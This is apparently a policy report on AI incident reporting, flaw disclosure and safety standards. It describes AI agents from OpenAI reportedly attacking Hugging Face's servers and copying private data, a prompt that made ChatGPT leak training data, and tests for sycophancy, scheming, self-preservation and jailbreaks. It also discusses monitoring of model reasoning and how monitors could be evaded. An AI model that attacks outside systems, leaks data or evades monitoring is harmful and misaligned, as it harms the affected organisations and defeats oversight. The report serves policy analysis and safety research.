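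California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, so nobody can use such a request to find out whether OpenAI or Anthropic told the state about these events. The Next Web reported that California's attorney general was investigating the Hugging Face attack and that 15 states had demanded that evidence be kept.

The AI Act leaves a gap by exempting "research, testing and development" on models that a company has not yet placed on the market. OpenAI has said that an unreleased research model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. If the exemption is read broadly, a developer whose unreleased model attacked a European company could avoid the duty to report it.

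The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose. This exclusion may not cover what happened on Hugging Face's servers, even though they were a real-world setting, because OpenAI never planned a trial there. The Commission told MLex (2026) that using a model internally might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each case separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty".

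According to OpenAI, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it has released, repeated one of the attacks in the Hugging Face case and copied some of Hugging Face's private data into a public dataset. If that model was already on the European market, the exemption for research on unreleased models is harder to apply to its part in the incident.

The Commission has pressed ahead without settling the question. By early September it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory move under the Act's rules for these models. The AI Office sent the more specific October requests after judging that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting. Among other things, it asked whether the attacks had affected organisations in the EU. Stanciuc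 describes a possible legal argument that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

California's and New York's laws cover unreleased models more clearly than the EU's rules do, because they apply once a developer starts training a frontier model. To close the main gap on each side, the states could follow the EU in requiring reports of serious security breaches that injured nobody, and the EU could follow the states by making clear that its reporting duty begins before release.

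### How aviation collects near misses

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they were allowed to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but no system passed the warning on to other airlines.

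The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports, with funding from the FAA. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics, none of whom NASA can punish.

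The system protects reporters' identities. Reporters put their name and contact details on a separate part of the form. NASA's analysts read the report, phone the reporter if they need to know more, and then return that part to the reporter with a date stamp. They keep no copy of it, and they remove other identifying details before adding the report to the public database. If they spot an urgent hazard, they warn the people who can fix it.

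The date stamp gives the reporter limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it won't fine the reporter or suspend their licence. This applies only if the reporter filed within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the FAA has not found another violation by the same person in the previous five years. Crimes, accidents and cases that reveal a lack of competence don't qualify. A federal regulation also stops the FAA from using the reports themselves for enforcement, except in cases of accidents and crimes.

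The system has collected more than two million reports and now receives roughly 100,000 a year. NASA doesn't verify most of them and warns that they can only establish a minimum for how often a type of event happens. The immunity also biases the reports, because pilots have the strongest reason to report a mistake when a controller has already noticed it.

### Which features would suit AI developers

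The separation from the regulator would probably transfer best to AI. An AI company may speak more openly to a body that can study a near miss but can't fine anyone for it. Neither California nor New York has created such a body. California's Office of Emergency Services can pass reports to other state agencies, and New York's office must consider sending them to the attorney general, who can sue.

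Removing identities from reports would work less well in AI than in aviation. Hundreds of thousands of people fly or maintain aircraft in the US, so a report without names could come from almost any of them. But a report about an unreleased model that attacked an outside company during a hacking test could come from only a few companies. Hiding engineers' names would still be useful even though readers will guess the company, since engineers may fear their employer more than the government.

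Immunity needs more care for AI companies than for pilots, because a company may save time or money by running tests with weak safeguards, whereas a pilot gains nothing from misreading an instruction. NASA's system excludes deliberate violations from immunity. An AI version could bar regulators from using a near-miss report as evidence against the developer but let them investigate the same event by other means. If they couldn't, a company could report a serious failure mainly to protect itself from punishment.

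AI developers also have an advantage over aviation in the 1970s, because their systems can record what an agent does. Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions by the agents that attacked it, according to Fortune, and OpenAI could go back through its agents' reasoning. An independent body could examine a random sample of such records from each developer. This would give it a rough estimate of how often near misses happen, which voluntary reports can't provide, and would show whether a developer that reports no near misses has actually had any.

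### Whether broad duties discourage voluntary sharing

The Frontier Model Forum wants clear, narrow definitions of what companies must report. It argues that broad definitions would bury important reports under trivial ones and make companies less willing to share near misses voluntarily.

The FAA's experience in 1975 seems to support this, but the pilots mainly feared punishment. Their programme was also voluntary, so it can't show what happens when reporting near misses becomes compulsory. In 2001, a new Danish law required air traffic controllers to report near misses, promised them confidentiality and freedom from punishment, and made it an offence not to report. Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Individual controllers in one small country differ from competing AI companies, but the result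 makes it unlikely that compulsion alone stops people from reporting.

The main objection to the Forum's position is that voluntary reporting misses the events companies most want to hide. The wiki case is some evidence for this, since OpenAI had said nothing publicly for weeks before outside researchers disclosed it. The evidence is inconclusive, because OpenAI may not have seen the episode as reportable, and outsiders don't know what it told other Forum members privately.

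Both sides could be right. For illustration, suppose a developer has 100 near misses in a year, of which 90 are routine and 10 are embarrassing.

| | Routine near misses reported | Embarrassing near misses reported | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary sharing only | 72 of 90 (80%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 73 |
| Broad mandatory duty | 36 of 90 (40%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | 42 |

The duty to report reduces the total number of reports by more than 40%, as the Forum fears, but companies report six of the ten embarrassing cases instead of one. Settling the argument therefore requires knowing what companies left out as well as how many reports they filed, which is another reason to examine samples of their records.

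A compromise would require a report whenever a model enters another organisation's systems without permission, even if it causes no measurable harm. This would clearly cover the attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and probably the wiki case. The rule is precise enough to meet the Forum's demand for clear definitions, and it should not produce many trivial reports. Near misses that stay inside a company could go to a protected channel like NASA's. The code of practice already links serious-incident and near-miss reporting to some extent, because it calls for data on related near misses when a developer reports a serious incident.

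Employees can also report what their company does not. The Commission has launched a confidential whistleblower tool for technology workers, according to Fortune (2026). SB 53 protects employees who report to the attorney general or a federal authority, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must also have reasonable cause to believe that their information reveals a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and many near misses would not meet that standard. According to LawAI, the law does not protect outside evaluators from retaliation, even though they may be the first to notice a problem.

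## How outside researchers take part and when findings are withheld

Outside evaluators need a developer's permission to test anything beyond a public product, and the terms of that permission affect what they can publish. A university team that queries a public chatbot can write what it likes about the answers, but a firm that tests an unreleased model has normally signed a confidentiality agreement.

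### Five routes to access

The terms below are typical, but individual agreements vary and companies rarely publish them.

| Route | Who pays | Who chooses the questions | Who controls publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public interface | The researcher | The researcher | The researcher, within the terms of service |
| Vetted access | The company gives credits or special access; the researcher finds the rest | The researcher proposes, the company selects | Usually the researcher |
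| Contract | The company, a government or the evaluator's donors | Both sides negotiate | Depends on the contract, often with a company review |
| Grant | A government, charity or industry fund | The funder sets the topic, the researcher the question | Usually the researcher |
| Secondment | The host or the researcher's employer | Mostly the host | Mostly the host |

Researchers who use the public interface have the most freedom but get the least information about the model. They can't switch off safeguards, and their safety tests may break the company's rules. Longpre and colleagues warned in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that researchers who try to make a model misbehave risk losing their accounts or being sued.

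Researchers apply for vetted access. For instance, the Researcher Access Program at OpenAI has offered up to $1,000 in credits for querying OpenAI's models. Recipients generally keep the right to publish, but the company chooses them and may prefer projects that are unlikely to embarrass it. Outsiders could detect this preference only if they saw the rejected applications.

Contracts can give outside researchers access to unreleased models and internal records, but they make the researchers less independent. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access and computing credits. Refusing payment removes one source of pressure, but the company still controls information. In its August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required the right to review and approve the text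 because METR had seen sensitive material.

Commercial evaluators have a further conflict of interest, which can also affect policy research. Three of the twelve people who wrote *AI Security Priorities*, the agenda that ranks information sharing highly, work for Irregular, a company that sells testing and auditing to AI developers and governments. Gekker and colleagues disclose this at length, conceding that several recommendations could expand Irregular's market and that the company's staff helped design the interviews and workshop behind the rankings. Specifications for top-tier security testing, which is close to what Irregular sells, ranked second among the most cost-effective priorities. RAND, the research institute where several other contributors work, had independent reviewers read the disclosure before they assessed the paper. The ranking may well be right, but it would be more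 convincing if people without a commercial interest in the results had run the workshop.

A grant lets a university hire people and rent computers, but it doesn't oblige any developer to give it access to a model, so grant holders often study public or open-weight models. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, one source of grants, began in 2023 with more than $10 million from companies and philanthropists. UK AISI's Alignment Project has offered grants of up to £1 million.

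A secondment temporarily places an outsider inside a company or a government institute. The visitor can ask colleagues questions and see how they use a model, which no interface allows. But a visitor who signs the host's confidentiality terms may leave knowing about a problem but unable to describe it to others.

Outside researchers with deep access are therefore rarely free to publish whatever they find. As with government testing, researchers and companies can ease this conflict by agreeing on publication terms before the results come in, for example a 30-day limit for requesting redactions.

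### From a flaw's discovery to its publication

Security researchers have long used a process called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the product's maker, gives the maker a set period to fix it, and then publishes the finding even if the fix is late.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues followed this routine with ChatGPT in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). When they asked the model to repeat a word such as "poem" forever, it eventually stopped and began reproducing passages from its training data, including people's contact details. Queries costing about $200 yielded more than 10,000 such passages. The team discovered the flaw on July 11, told OpenAI on August 30, and published on November 28, after the customary 90 days.

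Models are harder to repair than ordinary software, where a patch usually removes the fault. A company can block requests to repeat a word forever, but the model still contains the memorised passages, and another prompt may extract them. The developer of an open-weight model can't even block the request.

A disclosure deadline puts pressure on the maker to repair a flaw, and it also allows for the chance that someone else finds the flaw before it is repaired. If that chance is 5% a month, it reaches 14% after three months and 46% after a year, so an embargo protects users less and less the longer a repair takes.

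Arrangements are weakest for warning other developers, since universities do not belong to the Frontier Model Forum's exchange. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025), written by specialists in software security, machine learning, law and policy, addresses this problem.

Their first proposal is a standard flaw report. It would list the system and version, the steps to reproduce the behaviour, the policy it violates, and estimates of its severity and frequency. Frequency needs its own entry because a model can give a harmful answer once and refuse the same prompt the next nine times, so an engineer who tries it twice may wrongly close the case.

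The second proposal is that developers run disclosure programmes covering more than security bugs, with a safe harbour for researchers who follow published rules. This would help, but a company's promise binds only that company, so a person whose data leaked during a test could still sue. Since 2022, US prosecutors have had a policy of not charging good-faith security researchers under the main computer crime law, but it is less clear that this covers someone testing whether a model encourages self-harm.

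Longpre and colleagues want a shared coordination centre to route reports to everyone a flaw may affect. A doctoral student who found a jailbreak in one model could file a single report instead of looking for the right contact at six companies. The centre could notify the other developers and the businesses that build on their models, and set a common publication date. Without one, the first company to announce its repair would give attackers a clue about the flaw in models that haven't been repaired.

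Such a centre would hold a collection of working attacks, making it a target for hackers, and would need staff to weed out worthless reports. Software security has had both problems for decades. A more basic weakness is that a developer could ignore a report from the centre just as it can ignore one from a student. The finder can threaten to publish, but that threat loses its force when the flaw is too dangerous to describe.

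### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Rival developers can also be outside evaluators. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results on August 27. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both used the same interface as ordinary developers, with some external safeguards relaxed so that filters would not interrupt the tests. Each company paid its own costs, chose its own questions and wrote its own report.

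Anthropic looked mainly at how models behave under pressure or temptation, such as whether they flatter users, help with misuse, or try to preserve themselves. It found o3 about as well aligned as its own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help simulated users with dangerous requests, including some about biological weapons. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, meaning it agreed with users when it shouldn't have.

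OpenAI's tests covered conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, factual errors and scheming. The Claude models did well at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's reasoning models. In the tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined far less often but got more answers wrong.

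Whether a model is safer answering more questions or fewer depends on how much harm its errors do. In an invented example, one model answers 30 of 100 hard questions, 20 correctly and 10 wrongly, and another answers 90, 50 correctly and 40 wrongly. The second model scores higher if only correct answers count. If each wrong answer subtracts one point, they tie at 10, and if each subtracts two, the first model scores 30 points higher. A shared standard would have to set this penalty before two companies' scores could be compared.

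The exercise had other limits. Each company had developed its tests on its own models and knew less about how to get the best performance from its rival's. Neither could inspect the other's training data or weights. Both had released newer models by the time the reports came out, so the results covered models that were already being replaced.

Access also depended on goodwill. Wired reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, though Anthropic said it would keep allowing safety tests. Neither company appears to have published a second round of mutual testing since. The single exercise shows that rivals can test each other's models without obvious commercial damage, but neither report contained a result that really hurt one of the companies, so it is unclear whether they would publish one.

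### Safety research that stays inside companies

Most safety research starts inside the companies, which decide whether to publish it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review and could hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. One employee told the newspaper that the company had stopped a paper showing its Gemini model to be less capable or less safe than rivals, and that it had stopped another, on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT, for fear of looking hostile. A person close to DeepMind replied that the company does not block papers on security vulnerabilities and regularly publishes them. Both accounts are anonymous, and they contradict each other. The ChatGPT paper is more relevant here, because an agreed channel for warning OpenAI would have removed the awkwardness.

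Publication lets others check a result and saves them from repeating a failure. If a training method seems to make a model honest but only teaches it to hide its mistakes, and nobody publishes that finding, every developer that tries the method will have to discover the problem independently or will miss it. Standards writers need the same evidence, because a standard that draws only on published successes will probably recommend methods that some company already knows to be unreliable.

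Companies have legitimate reasons to hesitate before publishing findings. A paper takes staff time and carries the usual trade-secret and legal risks. Detailed descriptions of a monitoring system can help people evade it. They can also end up in the training data of later models, which might then learn what the monitor detects. Most of these problems come from publishing the details, so a company could usually report how often a monitor failed, and on what kind of task, without including the prompts that evaded it.

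A company could first share a study with other developers, as a compromise between publishing and withholding it. Lawyers and press officers may approve this more readily than a public paper, since a rival's safety team is less likely to publicize an embarrassing result. But university researchers still wouldn't see the study, and nobody outside the group could check whether the companies had interpreted the evidence correctly.

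A register of studies would address selective publication more directly. A developer would list each major safety study with an outside body before knowing the result, and later either publish the study or give a reason for withholding it. Medicine uses registers of clinical trials this way. The register would not have to reveal the study's methods. If many entries stayed unpublished, outsiders would at least ask why.

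### The cryptographic discoveries of 2026

In late 2026, AI companies handled two sets of cryptography discoveries in opposite ways. News reports often confused the two sets.

| | Anthropic's lattice results | The unpublished weaknesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Found by | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| Affects | New encryption meant to resist quantum computers, in theory | Some encryption in use today |
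| Who saw it early | Several outside cryptographers, from November 16 | The US government |
| What the public got | Four papers on November 30 | A warning on December 2, without technical details |
| Outside assessment | Published on November 30 | None published |

The published results concern lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main "post-quantum" standards. Martin (2026) explains in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper gives a new attack for a quantum computer, while the other three support the security of lattice systems. Rumours had been building for two weeks by then, including false claims that somebody had broken RSA, one of the most widely used encryption methods. On November 29, Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that researchers had set up the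 Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) to assess such advances.

The group published its assessment on the same day as the papers, because Anthropic had given several of its members two weeks with the results. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks when applied to the current US standards. It matters because the computation it needs grows more slowly than that of older attacks once keys are large enough. As an invented example, suppose an old attack on a key of size *n* needs 2^(*n*/5) steps and a new one needs 2^(10(log₂ *n*)²). At *n* = 1,024, the old attack takes about 2²⁰⁵ steps and the new one takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so the new attack is far slower. At *n* = 16,384, the old attack takes about 2³²⁷⁷ steps and the new one takes 2¹⁹⁶⁰, so the new attack is faster. Such an attack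 endangers nobody today, but it means that larger keys add less protection than designers had assumed.

Publishing therefore had few drawbacks, and it brought benefits quickly. CIRG expects other researchers to improve the attack. It recommends that users choose the highest security level they can support, combine systems with different foundations, and continue the move to post-quantum encryption. NIST (2026) responded on December 3 that it remained confident in its standards.

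The other discoveries stayed private. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that since the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken any encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The public learned of the disclosures on December 2. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that three US cybersecurity bodies then announced discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said these posed no immediate and widespread threat. Eight technology companies backed the accompanying call for faster migration (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

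Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI added in a joint statement that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed, and are unrelated to the lattice papers. Both companies are moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, instead of over several years, and strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. They named no algorithm and gave no date for publishing their methods. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, points out that the public could not tell whether the findings weaken some assumptions or break a system completely.

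Withholding the details also did not stop experts from piecing together clues within days. Soghoian (2026) collects these clues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, looked at which methods the NSA told operators to remove and inferred that the discovery might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him something similar about one such curve. Neither account is confirmed. But advice on what to replace inevitably gives clues about what is weak, so officials could not protect users without also helping attackers to guess. Soghoian worries that people who guess wrongly will rush their upgrades and bring down important systems.

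### Whether to slow the research as well

By December the government was reportedly trying both to withhold results and to stop the research that produces them. Reuters cited two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, and one of them dated Anthropic's pause to October (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). VandeHei also reports a request but found it unclear whether every company had complied. According to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026), by December 8 the agency was disputing such reports and denying that it was slowing AI. The joint statement does not mention a pause.

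The same sources said the NSA was considering rules under which people in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, the agency would see significant findings first, and companies would limit what their customers could do. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Geo News adds that some foreign cryptographers could have their own work classified and lose the right to read it.

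Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts limited secrecy. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that companies should disclose dangerous discoveries carefully, giving users time to respond, and should work closely with security agencies and academic cryptographers. But she opposes slowing the research itself. People trust an encryption system because many experts have tried to break it and failed, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument, which the joint statement cites, doesn't depend on that.

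The best reply to Goldwasser is that a pause reduces the risk of theft, even if it never stops foreign researchers from finding the same thing. A method can't leak from a company's servers if nobody has discovered it yet, and VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work.

How much a pause achieves depends on how soon others would find such weaknesses anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that a third group with a similar model could do the same. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind. If that gap also applied to cryptography, the pause would already have used up about two-thirds of it, and defenders would have learned nothing new about which systems to replace first. On this evidence Goldwasser has the stronger case,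 provided that the companies can keep their results from being stolen, which outsiders can't check.

OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that the government is right to decide "who sees what when". That gives broad discretion to the NSA, which breaks codes as well as protecting American systems, and may have its own uses for unrepaired weaknesses. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about these flaws, a question that only people with access to classified information can answer. He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak, and to have NIST rather than the NSA speak for it in public.

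Such briefings could follow the example of the lattice papers, which a small group of outsiders read in confidence before publishing a judgement. A similar group could confirm which systems the unpublished weaknesses affect and how urgently users should replace those systems, and agree on a date for reviewing what remains secret. Naming the systems would narrow an attacker's search, but after a week of public guesswork about elliptic curves, the attackers most able to use that information have probably started looking there already.

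## How shared safety standards are written

According to OpenAI, its newest monitoring of models' written reasoning would have given early warning of the Hugging Face attack. Other developers run similar hacking tests and could take the same precaution. But they can't tell from reading about it how good their own monitoring has to be, and they aren't obliged to copy it. A standard can set a minimum quality for the monitoring, and a law or contract can then make it compulsory.

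### From one company's method to a standard

If a standards committee took up this kind of monitoring, the work would go through seven steps, and companies would have to reveal something different at each.

| Step | What happens | What a company has to reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | Developers and evaluators show that the monitoring catches dangerous behaviour | How often it worked and failed, and on which tasks |
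| Draft | A few experts write the requirement and a test for it | Enough of the method for another company to repeat it |
| Comment | Outsiders point out errors, costs and loopholes | Its objections, and often why it can't comply |
| Consensus | The committee settles serious disagreements | What it would accept instead |
| Publication | The standards body issues the text | Nothing new |
| Conformity check | An assessor compares the company's practice with the text | Internal records, and usually access to the system |
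| Revision | The committee corrects the text in the light of experience | What has gone wrong since the last version |

Most of what developers disclose to a standards committee is voluntary until someone checks whether they conform to the standard. A developer that knows its monitoring fails on long tasks can sit on the committee, comment on every draft and never mention the failure. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares developers' published safety frameworks with standards. These frameworks are an obvious starting point for a draft, but they describe what a company intends to do, and the committee also needs to know how well it worked.

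The two main international standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on important points from any major interest. This does not require unanimity, so a single developer has no formal veto. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so a committee can hardly treat one of them as a minor interest. The talks also bring competitors together, which creates an antitrust risk if they start agreeing on what not to release.

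The conformity check reveals the most, but it can still miss a lot. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) reviews each provision of a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June. She notes that the proposal's yearly audits would test whether a developer follows its own framework, but not whether its public report is complete or its redactions are justified. She suggests that developers file an unredacted version of the report with a regulator.

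### Guidance, formal standards and the European code

The main procedures differ most in who has the last word.

| | NIST and CAISI guidance | ISO/IEC standards | CEN-CENELEC standards | EU code of practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | Agency staff write; anyone can comment | Experts sent by national standards bodies | The same, plus EU-funded groups for consumers, workers, small firms and the environment | 13 independent experts wrote; nearly 1,000 participants commented |
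| Decision rule | The agency decides | National bodies vote: two-thirds of the committee's participating members in favour, no more than a quarter of all votes against | National bodies hold a weighted vote | The experts settled the text; the Commission and member states judged whether it was adequate |
| Public record | Drafts, and usually the comments | Drafts at the enquiry stage; the final text is for sale | The same | Three drafts and the final text, all free |
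| Time taken | About 18 months for the 2023 AI risk framework | Often about three years | Just over three years from the first request to the adoption of EN 18286 | Just over nine months |
| Legal effect | None by itself | None by itself | Presumption of compliance, once the Commission cites the standard | Signatories can use it to show compliance |
| Current state | Draft practices for benchmark tests went out for comment in early 2026 | ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI, published in 2023 | EN 18286, on quality management, adopted in July 2026 | Endorsed in August 2025 and in use |

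In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told CAISI to develop guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) mentions one product of this work, the draft on automated benchmark tests. An agency can move quickly because it doesn't need anyone's vote. For the same reason, its guidance can change with the administration. The guidance can still gain some legal weight indirectly. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practice into their safety frameworks.

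European standards have a stronger legal effect. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard that supports a particular law. If it approves the result, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and authorities must then presume that a company following the standard complies with the parts of the law that the standard covers. The current request concerns high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It doesn't cover the AI Act's separate duties for general-purpose models, so frontier developers would still have no such standard for those duties even if all the requested standards were completed.

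The standards are also late. According to slides from the Council of the EU, the Commission first requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, then set a new deadline of August 2026. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC asked a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026. They also decided to skip the final vote on a standard if its public enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from such an enquiry would then have to wait for the next version. A loophole spotted during the enquiry could therefore remain in the published standard. The two bodies call the measure exceptional and temporary.

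EN 18286 is the standard furthest along. It covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to keep its work consistent and documented. CEN's progress record, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), shows the approval stage closing on June 11 and lists the standard as not yet harmonised. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to July 12 and its entry into force to October 14. Adoption alone doesn't bring the presumption of compliance. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first reviews the substance of a published standard and then decides whether to cite it.

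The European Commission reviewed whether ISO/IEC 42001 could meet the AI Act's quality management rules and decided that it couldn't, partly because "risk" means different things in the two texts. ISO's management standards deal largely with risks to an organisation's own objectives, while the Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and rights. A developer with a valid ISO certificate could therefore still have most of the work of complying with the Act left to do.

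The code of practice for general-purpose models exists because the Act's duties for those models began in August 2025, long before any standard could be ready. The Act lets a company rely on the code to show compliance until a harmonised standard appears. Drafting began on September 30, 2024. The independent experts writing the code published drafts in November, December and March, and the final text on July 10, 2025, about ten weeks after the legal deadline. Participants could comment but not vote, so no company could block any of the text. A company could still refuse to sign, as Meta did, or sign only part of the code, as xAI did when it signed only the safety and security chapter. The companies that train general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the experts, which campaigners criticised as privileged access.

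### Who sits on the European committees

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, has complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies. The group argues that a few large companies dominate JTC 21, the CEN and CENELEC committee that writes European AI standards. In a January 2025 report, it classed 55% of the committee's 143 members as coming from companies or consultancies.

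The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it has no official figures, but cited a March 2025 questionnaire according to which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. This seems to contradict the campaigners' figure, but a self-employed consultant with corporate clients could be a "consultancy" in one count and an "independent" in the other. The Commission gave no separate share for civil society, and the questionnaire's results are on a platform that requires a login. Headcounts are also a crude measure of influence, because an employee who is paid to spend every Monday on a draft will influence it more than a volunteer who reads it in her spare time.

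Cost is a problem for any group without a commercial reason to take part. An expert who gives one day a week for three years spends about 140 working days on a committee, which would cost €84,000 at a hypothetical rate of €600 a day. The EU gives the European Trade Union Confederation an average of €366,000 a year for its work on standards in all fields, including AI. The consumer group ANEC gets €1.37 million and Small Business Standards €1.65 million. A Commission evaluation found that EU money mostly offsets these groups' costs, although they still name the length and expense of the process among their main difficulties.

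The money does bring some influence. Small Business Standards chairs the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and ANEC has experts in every working group. "Dominated" is therefore too strong a word for the committee's formal structure, though it may still describe the drafting itself.

Outsiders can't easily check how the standards are written, because the rules keep working documents inside the committees and forbid participants to reveal who said what. The committees' platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, so even Commission officials can't use it to find out who employs them. Corporate Europe Observatory wants the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and make sure that consultants name their clients. It also wants the committees' minutes and working documents made public. The Commission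 replied that it must refuse access to preparatory documents because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The list of employers could be published while keeping remarks anonymous, which may help experts disagree with their employers. Publishing a draft about quality management also wouldn't help an attacker.

CEN's members also charge for the finished standards, including EN 18286. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission accepts this, but only for standards it has already cited in the Official Journal. A small company or charity may therefore have to pay to read a standard while deciding whether to object to its citation.

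### Whether developers should write the rules

The Commission responds to the charge of industry dominance by saying that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that private companies will be the main users of those specifications. Mueller and Yoo (2026), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, go further and defend private, voluntary standards as the best available way to govern AI, provided that the process is open to many interests. They call this a "second-best" approach for a world where ideal governance is unattainable. In September, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued similarly in Europe that industry practice changes quickly and could prevent a race to the bottom if it develops alongside government oversight (Borak, 2026, *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*).

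*The path for federal frontier AI governance*, a proposal from the policy group ARI, accepts that companies have the deepest expertise but argues that "those who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them". It recommends giving a government authority the final say.

A committee can resolve much of this dispute by separating the choice of test method from the choice of pass mark. A developer knows better than anyone how many false alarms its monitoring produces and what it costs to run, but it has no special knowledge of how much risk the public should accept, and it has a financial interest in the answer. Companies could therefore supply the evidence and draft the test method, while people with no stake in the result set the pass mark. But a method can also be lenient, for instance if it uses only easy cases, so someone independent has to understand it well enough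 to notice.

### The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI

By the summer of 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted outside testing before release and an institution that could set standards, certify compliance and limit access to dangerous systems, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). All three wanted the United States to lead. On September 9, OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that the company would work on common standards with other developers "with or without government support". He presented these standards as a complement to mandatory federal rules.

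Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began discussing a safety standards body before Amodei's essay of September 12, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with the other two. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea, Gold (2026) wrote in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*.

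On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies plan to launch a standards body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. It is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and is separate from SAFE, the incident exchange that NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance proposed in August. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. The White House then told the three companies to agree among themselves first.

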